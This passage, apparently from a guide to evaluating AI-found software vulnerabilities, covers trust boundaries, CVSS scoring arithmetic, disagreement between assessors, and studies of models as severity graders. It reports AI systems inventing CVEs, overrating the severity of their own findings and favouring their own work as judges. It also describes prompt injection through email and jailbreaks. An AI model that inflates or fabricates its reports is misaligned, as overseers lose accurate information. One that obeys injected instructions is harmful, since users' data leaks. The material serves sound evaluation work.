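| Langchain-Chatchat, a question-answering program | No account | Yes, if strangers can reach it in the tested deployment |
| Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications | An account that anyone can register | Yes, with registration as one extra step |
| LiteLLM, a gateway to AI models | An existing account | Yes, unless that account is meant to control the server |
| Windsurf, a code editor | Able to put text where the editor's AI assistant will read it | Yes |

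Windsurf is the clearest case because the developer using the editor approved nothing, and the author of the text had no rights on the developer's computer. OX found that the other editors it tested required some action from the user. If the user approves a command they can read, the grader can reasonably call that a decision to trust. Clicking an "install" button that hides the command is much weaker evidence of trust.

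OX's best evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms and that three of the ten listed products already had patches. It also found over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but these figures are less informative because a server that uses MCP is at risk only if an untrusted person can influence the command. The advisory's list has only nine different CVE numbers because one appears twice. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Smimite thought the report was worth reading but its headline was broader than the technical finding.

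OX has a good argument for changing the toolkits anyway, because one change there would spare thousands of developers from each having to solve the same problem. Anthropic's refusal leaves that work to developers who may not know they need to do it. But the protocol's design still doesn't cross a trust boundary in products where only the owner writes the configuration. If an AI system had found all ten flaws, an evaluator measuring harm could count each confirmed product, while one measuring skill should note that the flaws came largely from a single idea.

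### Attacks that AI vendors call expected behaviour

Other AI companies have given answers similar to Anthropic's. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 48 mentioned AI-related flaws. Seven vendors excluded attacks that result from expected model behaviour, and eight excluded reports with too little demonstrable impact.

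A vendor may call a behaviour "expected" because it intends the behaviour, as Anyscale intends Ray to run code, or merely because it predicts the behaviour, since language models are known to make certain mistakes. Only intent supports a claim of trust by design. For example, an AI assistant that reads its user's email may be fooled by instructions hidden in a message, an attack called *prompt injection*. Its vendor may expect this to happen sometimes, but the assistant reads messages from strangers by default, so the vendor can't claim that only trusted people supply its input. If a stranger's message makes the assistant send out the user's private files, the stranger has crossed a boundary.

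Most of the policies are consistent with this. Among the vendors that mentioned unauthorised access to data, nine accepted reports of it and none refused them. Eight accepted reports of authorisation flaws and none refused them, while ten accepted reports of prompt injection and four refused them. One policy accepts certain reports only when the model's output changes "the state of a victim's account or data", which is nearly the definition of a boundary crossing. These numbers are small and come from stated policies, which may differ from how vendors treat the reports they get.

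Vendors were much less willing to accept *jailbreaks*, in which a user prompts a model into breaking its safety rules. Three accepted them and eight didn't. Google's reason was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". If so, the user gains no access to anyone else's data, and a grader measuring access should exclude it. A jailbreak would count under a threat model in which the vendor promises not to give its own users dangerous instructions. Some vendors run separate programmes for such reports.

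The policies' other reasons for exclusion don't depend on whether the attacker gains anything. Two vendors excluded flaws that they can't patch, which may be a sensible way to manage a bounty budget but doesn't change what the attacker gains. Five excluded attacks that researchers can't reproduce reliably. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so an attack may well fail nine times out of ten. If the tenth attempt gets another customer's data, the grader should count the attack and record its success rate.

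## Giving the flaw a severity score

A flaw that crosses a trust boundary may still be minor, so a grader usually has to rate its severity too. Vendors and public databases mostly use CVSS, a scoring system maintained by the non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST released version 4.0 in November 2023, but many published scores still use version 3.1, and the two versions treat trust boundaries differently.

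### The version 3.1 ratings

People normally quote the *base score*, which describes the flaw itself and leaves out whether anyone is attacking it and how a particular owner has protected the software. An assessor gives the flaw eight ratings, and a formula replaces most of them with fixed weights. The weights below come from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*.

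| Rating | What the assessor decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required | What rights the attacker needs first | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether somebody else must do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
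| Scope | Whether the damage reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (three ratings) | How much secrecy, correctness or uptime the attacker destroys | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical.

FIRST tells assessors to count only what the attacker gains. If an attacker could already read a file and can now also change it, the assessor rates the effect on integrity and leaves confidentiality at None. A grader makes the same before-and-after comparison for privileges. The tennis club's settings page scores 0 under this rule, because the secretary gains nothing and the formula returns 0 when there is no impact.

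Another of FIRST's rules, less helpful to a grader, requires the assessor to assume that the software is in whatever configuration the attack needs. A flaw in a feature that almost nobody turns on therefore gets the same base score as an equivalent flaw in a feature that everybody uses. An evaluator whose threat model specifies default settings has to check separately whether the attack works under them.

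### Working out a score by hand

The formula first combines the three impact ratings:

Combined impact = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

If Scope is unchanged, the rest is short:

Impact = 6.42 × Combined impact

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Score = Impact + Exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

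Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, with low complexity and no help from a user, and that destroys all confidentiality, integrity and availability. The combined impact is 1 − 0.44³, or 0.915, and multiplying by 6.42 gives 5.873. If the attacker needs no privileges, exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.887. The sum is 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8.

If the attacker must already be an administrator, the privileges weight drops from 0.85 to 0.27 and exploitability falls to 1.235. The sum is now 7.108, which rounds up to a score of 7.2. The 2024 Palo Alto Networks flaw that lets an administrator gain root privileges has the same score under CVSS version 3.

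When Scope changes, the formula for impact is different:

Impact = 7.52 × (Combined impact − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Combined impact − 0.02)¹⁵

The weight for high privileges also rises from 0.27 to 0.5, the weight for low privileges rises from 0.62 to 0.68, and the formula multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. For the administrator's flaw, impact becomes 6.048 and exploitability 2.286. Their sum is 8.334, and 1.08 × 8.334 is 9.001, which rounds up to 9.1.

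| Privileges required | Scope | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 9.8 | Critical |
| High | Unchanged | 7.2 | High |
| High | Changed | 9.1 | Critical |

So one judgement about a boundary turns a high-severity flaw into a critical one. The change adds 1.89 points before rounding, and 1.05 of them come from a smaller reduction for needing administrator rights. This makes some sense, since being the administrator of one system doesn't entitle anyone to control another.

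Adding an invented precondition lowers a severity score surprisingly little. One of the reports Hellkamp received depended on an attacker already having an application's secret key, which they could use to take control of the server. FIRST lists needing shared secrets as a reason to rate attack complexity as high, which lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.1. The report would still be labelled high severity, although it gave no reason to think the key would ever leak.

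### What Scope means

FIRST groups components by *security authority*, the mechanism that decides who may use what, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. Scope changes only if a flaw's impact reaches something that a different authority controls. FIRST also writes that Scope changes when the impact "breaches a security/trust boundary" and reaches components beyond it, which a grader could easily misread to mean that every boundary crossing changes Scope.

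On the booking page, one member can read another's phone number. That crosses a trust boundary, but the site controls access to both members' data, so Scope is unchanged. If the secretary could use the settings page to run programs on the rented machine, Scope would change, because the hosting company's operating system controls who can do that.

Many cases are harder to score. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, even if the database has its own accounts and permissions. By analogy, an assessor could treat a firewall's operating system as part of the firewall and give a score of 7.2 to a flaw that lets an administrator gain root. Another assessor, applying the same page of the specification, could argue for 9.1 because the operating system enforces its own permissions.

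The gain rule causes trouble here too. An assessor who rates the required privileges as high is assuming that the attacker already has significant control over the vulnerable component. If the assessor also rates all three impacts as high with Scope unchanged, the attacker must still gain a great deal over that same component. Both can be true, as with a firewall that keeps its administrators away from the underlying system, but a score of 7.2 for a flaw that only an administrator can exploit is a good reason to ask what the administrator couldn't do before.

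### Scoring the tennis club's findings

A CVSS assessor assumes that the flaw exists. Suppose someone scores the tennis club's three findings from the AI system's reports without checking them, and rates the exposure of some members' phone numbers as a low loss of confidentiality.

| Finding | Ratings taken from the report | Unchecked score | Score after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search box | No privileges, low confidentiality impact | 5.3 | No score, because the flaw isn't real |
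| Settings page | High privileges, high availability impact | 4.9 | 0 |
| Booking page | Low privileges, low confidentiality impact | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The unchecked scores put the findings in exactly the wrong order. If the assessor rates the loss of phone numbers as high, the booking page rises to 6.5, but the imaginary search-box flaw rises to 7.5 and stays at the top.

*AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of the 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository. The fake CVEs still reached the US government's vulnerability database, and one received the maximum severity score of 10.

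CVSS version 3.1 has an optional rating for how confident people are that a flaw exists, but it has little effect. The least confident value, "unknown", multiplies the score by 0.92, so a 10 becomes a 9.2 and stays critical. Version 4.0 has no such rating.

### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 removed Scope. The assessor now rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the *vulnerable system*, which contains the flaw, and once for any *subsequent systems* affected as a result. If the tennis club's secretary could run programs on the rented machine, the assessor would rate the impact on the site as None, because the secretary already controls it, and the impact on the machine as High. Under version 3.1, the assessor would record only the worse outcome, so a reader couldn't tell which system the attacker had damaged.

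FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) also replaces the formula. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 sets of similar severity and asked experts to compare examples from the sets. The group used their answers to rank the sets, decide where each severity level should begin, and spread the sets over the scores available in each level. To score a new flaw, a calculator looks up the flaw's set and adjusts the score slightly for where the flaw falls within that set.

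The administrator's flaw from the worked example scores 8.6 under version 4.0 if it affects only the vulnerable system. It would score 9.3 if it needed no privileges, so needing administrator rights takes off 0.7 points, compared with 2.6 in version 3.1. The reduction is smaller because, for an attack over a network that needs no user interaction, FIRST puts flaws that need an ordinary account in the same set as flaws that need an administrator, and only the small adjustment separates them. With an ordinary account, the flaw scores 8.7. An evaluator who cares whether an attacker needs a member's login or the secretary's will learn almost nothing from the 0.1-point difference, and should read the Privileges Required rating instead.

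A misjudged boundary can still distort the score, even with Scope split up. If the assessor decides that the administrator's flaw also does high damage to a subsequent system, the score rises above 9 and the flaw is critical again. If they rate that damage as low, the score doesn't change, because FIRST's procedure puts None and Low in the same set and makes no adjustment between them. The split does help readers see which system the assessor thought would be harmed, so they can dispute that one rating.

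Some smaller changes bring the ratings closer to the questions a grader already asks:

- Accounts that people can create for themselves generally don't count as a privilege requirement. If the tennis club lets anyone register, the booking-page flaw needs no privileges.
- A new rating, Attack Requirements, covers conditions that arise naturally in a deployment, such as the attacker needing a position on the network between two machines. Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to defeat.
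- User Interaction distinguishes a victim who merely opens a page from one who has to dismiss a warning or import a file.

FIRST kept the rule in CVSS 4.0 that an assessor must assume the target has any special configuration the attack needs, so the base score still doesn't show whether a flaw exists under default settings.

### Severity used as risk

Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* covers objections to CVSS itself and to how organisations use it. The usual objection to how they use it is that they treat the base score as a measure of risk and fix the highest-scoring flaws first. A flaw rated 9.8 on a machine with no network connection may be a smaller risk than one rated 7.2 that criminals are exploiting. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was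 equivalent to picking flaws at random. They studied an earlier version of CVSS, but later versions share its basic design.

FIRST largely agrees with the complaint. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity, not risk. Version 4.0 also introduced labels that show which ratings a score includes. CVSS-B means base ratings alone, with a T added for *threat* ratings (whether attackers have used the flaw) and an E for *environmental* ratings (how a particular owner has set up and protected the software). FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding both threat and environmental ratings.

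This answer is reasonable, but vendors and databases typically publish only the base score, which leaves each organisation to fill in the rest for its own machines. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams need to know whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, which of their machines have it, and what those machines do for the business. With over 100,000 CVEs published by mid-November, few teams would have time to work that out by hand for each one.

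The environmental ratings are useful to an evaluator because they can reflect the threat model. If the test assumes a network that the internet can't reach, the evaluator can change the attack vector from Network to Adjacent, an example that FIRST gives.

A flaw that an AI system has just discovered has no recorded attacks, so including the threat rating lowers its severity score. Palo Alto Networks lowered its score for the 2026 administrator-to-root flaw in this way. The lower score may help a customer decide what to patch today, but it is misleading in a capability evaluation, which measures what an attacker could do with the flaw before anyone else knew about it.

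### Arithmetic on rankings

In 2021 Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued in *Time to Change the CVSS?* that nobody had justified the scoring formula, either formally or with evidence. They objected that the ratings are *ordinal*, meaning that they rank things without measuring the distance between them. A flaw is worse if an attacker needs no privileges than if they need an ordinary account, and less serious still if they need an administrator's. But the definitions don't explain why these levels are worth 0.85, 0.62 and 0.27, or why a formula should multiply such numbers together and add the result to something else.

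According to FIRST, its working group assigned ratings and a severity level to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the consultants Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its output matched those levels. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw that the experts considered high might score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. On this account, the weights were chosen to make the formula agree with the experts and aren't measurements of anything.

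NIST (2022), the US standards agency that also runs the government's vulnerability database, compared the formula's scores with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS. They differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This suggests that the formula summarises those experts' views fairly well, but it can't show that the experts are right, or that going from 3 to 4 represents the same increase in severity as going from 8 to 9.

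Version 4.0 answers more of the objection because it starts from comparisons between flaws and drops the weights. FIRST's list of contributors includes some of the critics (Spring, two of his co-authors and Massacci). But its final scores are still positions in a ranking, which the group spaced out to fit the old severity levels.

Evaluators therefore shouldn't average or add CVSS scores. A system that finds two flaws rated 4.9 has not done as much as one that finds a single 9.8, and the difference between averages of 7.3 and 6.9 means very little. It is safer to count the findings at each severity level and list separately any that would change level if a single disputed rating changed, such as the administrator's flaw that came to 9.001.

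### Disagreement between assessors

A score's reliability also depends on the person choosing the ratings, and even the same person may not score a flaw the same way twice. Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* and found that they rated common types of vulnerability inconsistently. When 59 of them later scored the same vulnerabilities again, 68% changed their severity ratings.

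NIST has published comparisons of its ratings with those of the organisations that submit CVEs. Each comparison covers 320 ratings, eight for each of 40 CVEs.

| Organisation | Date of comparison | Ratings that matched NIST's |
|---|---|---|
| VulDB, a vulnerability database | October 2025 | 204 (63.7%) |
| VulnCheck | January 2026 | 319 (99.7%) |
| Wordfence, which specialises in WordPress security | April 2026 | 264 (82.5%) |

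These percentages are for single ratings, and a score depends on all eight. If mismatches fell at random, a match rate of 82.5% per rating would mean that all eight ratings matched for only about one flaw in five. In practice, mismatches cluster in the same flaws, so the true share is probably higher. The three figures also aren't a ranking of the organisations' skill, since some kinds of flaw are much easier to rate than others.

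NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Wordfence as of 04/09/2026* (2026) includes a flaw, CVE-2019-25212, that Wordfence rated medium and NIST rated high because they disagreed about what an administrator gains by exploiting it. Both agreed that the attacker must be an administrator and can read everything. Wordfence thought the attacker gained nothing else, which gives a score of 4.9. NIST thought the attacker could also alter data and take the system down, which gives 7.2.

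Scorers also disagree about how much access the attacker starts with. For CVE-2024-4596, VulDB stated that an attacker needs no privileges, and NIST stated that they need low ones. NIST's reason, recorded in its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 10/15/2025* (2025), is that the attacker "as 'user' is mentioned, but not identified as high privileges". The analyst seems to have worked from the wording of a description, so a second score from NIST isn't necessarily based on a separate examination of the software.

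Bug bounty reports show the same pattern. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), which mainly studies how language models overrate severity, looks closely at four reports and finds that two published human ratings disagreed on three of them. Four reports are far too few to estimate how often such ratings disagree.

FIRST has tried to reduce disagreement with clearer definitions and worked examples. It also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the *vector string*, a line of abbreviations that records every rating. This rule is the most useful one for evaluators because two graders can rate a finding independently, compare strings, and quickly see whether they disagree about the attacker's position or about the gain. If they had recorded only the scores, such as 4.9 and 7.2, they would have to rate the finding again to locate the disagreement.

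### How NIST narrowed its scoring in April 2026

Until 2026, NIST tried to analyse every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database, and it added its own severity score even if the submitting organisation had provided one. NIST (2026) announced that it would end both practices on 15 April. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST had analysed almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but was still falling behind. On the day of the change, the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported.

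Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that NIST now gives priority to CVEs on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, in software that the federal government uses, and in critical software such as operating systems. The database still includes other CVEs, but NIST doesn't schedule them for analysis, and it has moved its backlog from before March 2026 into that category. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has provided one. Anyone can email to ask for one, and NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

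The choice is sensible for an overloaded agency, but it makes published scores harder to use as evidence about AI. For many CVEs, the only score now comes from the organisation that assigned the identifier, which may be the software's vendor or, under the CVE Program's pilot, the AI company whose model found the flaw. Either one has a reason to prefer a particular score. NIST's scores from before and after April also aren't directly comparable, because NIST now chooses which flaws to analyse partly by how much they matter, so average severity could rise even if the flaws themselves had not changed.

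NIST may change the process again. In August it asked for public comments on modernising the database to cope with AI-driven vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

### Libraries, and maintainers who won't score

CVSS is least reliable for libraries, since the effect of a library flaw depends on the program that uses the library. FIRST advises scoring a library flaw for a reasonable worst case, stating the assumptions, and rescoring it for each program that includes the library. For example, a flaw in an image library would get its own score for a program that accepts pictures from strangers on the internet.

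The advice is fine if people follow all of it, but usually every product that contains the library gets the library's worst-case score, and nobody recalculates it. For example, a scanner that copies the library's score would report MongoDB's unreachable Brotli flaw at full severity. An evaluator who has already chosen a named application for the reachability check should score the flaw in that application and ignore the library's score.

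Some maintainers, such as the Linux kernel's CVE team, refuse to score flaws. In January 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explained in a post called *CVSS is dead to us* that curl wouldn't score them either. He argued that a library's developers can't know how other people use it, so any score they gave would be a guess. Curl uses four severity levels instead.

If a project refuses to give a flaw a CVSS score, someone else may still assign one. When curl published a flaw that it rated low, without a CVSS score, CISA's staff gave it a 9.1, which they later lowered. Readers should check who assigned a CVSS score, because the people who know the code best may have declined to give one.

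### Other ways to rate a flaw

Several other systems rank flaws, and they differ in how much attention they pay to boundaries.

| System | What it rates | How it treats the attacker's starting position |
|---|---|---|
| SSVC | How soon somebody should act | Asks how exposed the system is, but not what rights the attacker needs |
| EPSS | How likely an attack is in the next 30 days | Only indirectly, through patterns in past attacks |
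| CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities | Whether attackers have used the flaw | Doesn't consider it |
| Chromium's guidelines | Severity, in four levels | Lowers the level if the attacker must break something else first |
| Claude Security | Severity, in four levels | Lowers the level for a login or other precondition |

Spring and several of the same colleagues developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to CVSS. The user follows a decision tree to an action such as "defer" or "fix immediately", rather than calculating a score. The path depends on a few questions, such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or partial control. Software suppliers and owners get different trees because they make different decisions.

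CISA's assessment of the 2024 administrator-to-root flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewalls used questions from SSVC. The answers are easy to check, but they don't record that the attacker had to be an administrator. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, part of the SSVC documentation, shows how to turn CVSS 4.0 ratings into decision tables, which would let a grader keep the Privileges Required rating and drop the numerical scores.

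The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also hosts, estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days. It uses a statistical model based on data from past attacks. EPSS covers only published CVEs, so it can't rate a flaw that an AI system has just found. A low estimate also doesn't mean that a flaw crosses no boundary, because attackers ignore most real vulnerabilities.

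CISA's list has a similar limitation. A listing shows that somebody found the flaw worth exploiting, which is better evidence of a gain than any score. But a flaw can be listed only after attackers find it and CISA hears about it, and a vendor that promptly fixes a flaw found by an AI system may prevent both. An evaluator who counted only listed flaws would give the system no credit for those that were disclosed and fixed before attackers could exploit them.

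The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Chrome, bases severity on named boundaries. Chrome runs each web page's code in a sandbox with few rights. A flaw is critical if it lets a page run code outside the sandbox with all the user's rights, and high if the page can run code only inside the sandbox. A sandbox escape alone would be critical by its effect, but Chromium's guidelines normally lower it to high because the attacker must first take over the sandboxed process.

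This system is the clearest of these about boundaries, and two Chromium engineers should choose the same level more often than two CVSS assessors would. It also rates each half of a two-step attack separately, which suits a project that has to fix both. An evaluator measuring harm would still grade the demonstrated pair as one critical finding. However, the levels make sense only for a browser, so every other kind of software would need its own list.

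Claude Security is a service in which Anthropic's models scan a customer's code. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* gives these levels:

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone can exploit the flaw over the network, with no login, no action by a victim and no special conditions, and can both read and change data |
| High | Serious impact, but the attacker needs a login or a victim's action, or the damage is partial |
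| Medium | Limited impact, with one realistic precondition such as a login |
| Low | Limited impact, and the attacker needs a login or a nearby network position, plus special conditions outside their control |

A flaw that requires a login can't be Critical, so the administrator's flaw that CVSS 3.1 can rate at 9.1 would be at most High here. That makes the headline count of critical flaws a better measure of dangerous findings, since it would include only flaws that someone could exploit without logging in. But the table doesn't distinguish a login that anyone can create from an administrator's login. It would also demote a flaw that exposes one payroll customer's records to another, and it has no obvious level for a flaw that needs no login but exposes only something trivial.

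The customer's threat model fills some of these gaps. Claude drafts it from the code, the customer's team can correct it, and Claude then uses it to decide which flaws to report and how to rate them. The same flaw can therefore be rated High in one company's project and Medium in another's, which is appropriate because the two companies may expose the software to different people. To add up findings from several projects, an evaluator would have to re-rate them all under a single threat model.

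## Checking the grader's severity ratings

When an AI system finds a flaw, the grader may be the same system, another model, a hired security firm or the software's maintainer.

### Who grades, and what biases them

Three kinds of grader rate the severity of flaws that Anthropic's programme finds in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude rates each finding when first analysing it, an outside firm rates the findings it reviews, and some maintainers add their own rating, usually in a published advisory.

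| Grader | Advantage | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The model that found the flaw | It has already read the code | It repeats any misunderstanding behind the finding |
| Another model | It is cheap and has no stake in the finding | It often makes the same mistakes as the first |
| A hired firm | Its staff can run the software and test the claim | The client may prefer high ratings |
| The maintainer | They know the code and how people use it | A high rating brings urgent work and worried users |

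There is good evidence that models overrate the severity of the vulnerabilities they find. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that Claude rated far more of Anthropic's published findings high or critical than maintainers did. OpenAI reports that it cut the rate of findings with overstated severity by more than 90% during trials of its code scanner, Codex Security. It doesn't give the starting rate, so many findings could still be overrated.

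A model's ratings also change from run to run. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that when the company gave the model the same prompt repeatedly, finding counts and severity rankings varied by as much as 30%.

Telling a model that it is grading its own work can also raise the rating. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate selections of story ideas. When the models didn't know who had made a selection, they showed no overall preference for their own, after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. When the researchers labelled a selection as the model's own, the average rating was about 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 when they labelled it as another model's. The labels had this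 effect whether or not they were true. Rating story ideas is very different from grading vulnerabilities, but hiding the finder's identity from the grader takes almost no effort.

A second model has no stake in the finding, but it may repeat the first model's mistakes. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models could rate over 31,000 CVEs from their descriptions. The best, GPT-5, matched 79% of the published ratings overall but only 72% for Privileges Required, where models often confused needing no account with needing an ordinary one. All six models were wrong about the effect on availability for the same 28.7% of CVEs. Combining their answers raised average accuracy by just one percentage point.

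Kuai, Jiang and colleagues found a similar problem in general question answering (*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, 2026). Some of the 18 models they tested failed on the same questions more often than the questions' difficulty would predict. The more a judge's errors overlapped with another model's, the more it tended to approve that model's wrong answers. Two models agreeing on a severity rating is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, particularly if they come from the same developer.

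Human graders need checking too. In Wunder and colleagues' survey of CVSS users, an assessment took about five minutes on average, and 30% of users had never read the CVSS documentation. Errors had more to do with unclear parts of CVSS than with inexperience, so hiring a more experienced firm may not make ratings much more consistent. The firm's main advantage is that it can reproduce the flaw.

Maintainers are usually the best judges of whether a flaw matters in ordinary use. Daniel Stenberg makes this case for curl in *CVSS is dead to us*, though a reader objected that maintainers don't control how people use their software and can only guess at it. Maintainers may also have money at stake. When Stenberg wrote the post in January 2025, curl's bug bounty paid according to the severity level its own team chose. There is no sign that this swayed the team, but an evaluator should know about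 any such arrangement before treating a maintainer's rating as the correct answer.

Anthropic's maintainer ratings also cover only some of the findings. Maintainers are unlikely to publish an advisory about a report they reject, so the findings with a maintainer's rating probably include too few of the weakest ones.

### How models rated 240 bug reports

The October 2026 study by Feng and colleagues is the most detailed test of models as severity graders. They collected 240 reports from Huntr, a platform where outsiders report flaws in AI software for a reward. For each report, the reporter and the vendor had agreed on a full set of CVSS ratings. Earlier studies mostly used short CVE descriptions, but this one used the long reports that graders receive, which include the reporter's account of what the flaw could lead to.

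Feng and colleagues had eight models rate the reports: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They used four prompting strategies, which varied in whether the prompt included a worked example and whether it told the model to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 already reasons before it answers, so they tested it with only two of the four, for a total of 30 combinations of model and prompt.

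The best combinations gave the correct severity level for 49.58% of reports. Answering "medium" every time would have scored 39.17%. With 240 reports, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six points, so even the best models were only modestly better than that constant answer. Training a small model on other reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, which biases that figure upward.

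The models were much more likely to rate a flaw too high than too low. Every combination overrated at least 45% of reports, and the worst overrated 91%. These figures count any excess, even a tenth of a point, so the 45% is less serious than it seems. In one combination, though, the errors were close to even, since the model underrated 47.9% of reports and so overrated at most 52.1%.

The results for low-severity flaws are worse. When the prompt included a worked example, no model gave a Low rating to more than one of the 25 reports whose agreed level was Low. Feng and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. A high rating needs only one believable route to serious harm, while a low rating needs evidence that no such route exists. Reports seldom include that evidence. The agreed level was High for 77 reports, but seven of the eight models rated more than 77 as High, and one rated 123 as High.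 Using such a model to count high-severity findings would inflate the total.

Some of the errors were in simple arithmetic. For one set of ratings with a correct score of 10.0, both DeepSeek-R1 and the larger Llama model answered 9.8. Llama's calculation included an invented numerical weight for Scope, which has none.

### Three errors behind the high ratings

To find out why the models overrated flaws, Feng and colleagues compared the models' reasons with the agreed ratings for four reports. They describe three errors.

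The models often rated a possible impact as if the attacker had achieved it. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and possibly compromise the system further. Overwriting a file doesn't reveal its contents, and the agreed rating for loss of confidentiality was None. Every model that gave a usable answer rated it High. DeepSeek-R1's explanation was that the attacker could go on to run code and then read data. That would sometimes be true, but an evaluator who credits only demonstrated chains should not count those later steps until somebody shows that they work.

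The models also mistook a large impact for a boundary crossing. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker damage all the system files on a computer. FIRST rates Scope as unchanged because Word and the files it can open are under the same security authority, but all eight models rated it as changed. GPT-4o's explanation was that the impact "crosses the application boundary". This error matters most for an evaluation that counts boundary crossings, because the model infers a crossing from the amount of damage, regardless of which security authority controls the files. A newer model rated the example correctly, though it may have memorized the answer from FIRST's published document.

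When information was missing, models tended to assume the worst. A report on one library flaw didn't specify who calls the faulty function, so the attacker might be anywhere on the internet or might need existing access to the machine. Models often noted that a report was incomplete and then gave it a higher rating, which GPT-4o described as being conservative.

Feng and colleagues argue that CVSS requires assessors to treat missing information as unknown. But NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that NVD analysts assume the worst case when a vendor withholds details, and that a vulnerability published with no details at all gets a 10.0. Models may have learned to do the same from such scores. In a capability evaluation, assuming the worst case rewards vague reports with higher severity ratings.

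*Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that when a description omits limiting factors, models tend to give the ratings usual for that type of flaw. A flaw of a type that outsiders can usually exploit might therefore get a high rating even if only an administrator can reach it. A single ambiguous word often determined whether a flaw was rated High or Critical.

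The 49.58% doesn't measure the accuracy of current models, because the newest of the eight tested dates from early 2025. Feng and colleagues reply that accuracy didn't rise steadily with capability among those eight, but that is weak evidence about much stronger models. The three errors come from only four reports, one of which Feng and colleagues picked because it was the only one with an agreed severity of None. They haven't counted how often each error occurs across all 240 reports.

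The agreed ratings are also biased, because the researcher who helped negotiate each one usually earns a larger reward for a higher rating. If this raised the agreed ratings, the models overrated the flaws by even more than the study found.

### A report form that separates claims from evidence

Feng and colleagues think part of the problem is that the report mixes what the reporter demonstrated with what they fear might follow. They propose a form with the fields below. The examples show how a grader might fill it in for the tennis club's booking-page flaw.

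| Field | What goes in it | Booking-page example |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The affected component, whose authority it runs under and what it governs | The booking page, under the club site's authority, which also governs members' details |
| F2 | The entry point and who controls the input | A request for a booking's details, which any member can send |
| F3 | Preconditions, such as settings, a login or an action by a victim | An ordinary member's account |
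| F4a | The ability the attacker gains | Reading any member's name and phone number |
| F4b | The effect that the demonstration showed | One test member saw another's phone number |
| F5 | Consequences the reporter claims, quoted exactly and not scored | "Could lead to identity theft" |
| F6 | Facts the report doesn't establish, listed for each rating | Whether anyone can register or the secretary approves each member |
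| F7 | A summary of the evidence, with no exploit code | The tester created two accounts and compared what each could see |

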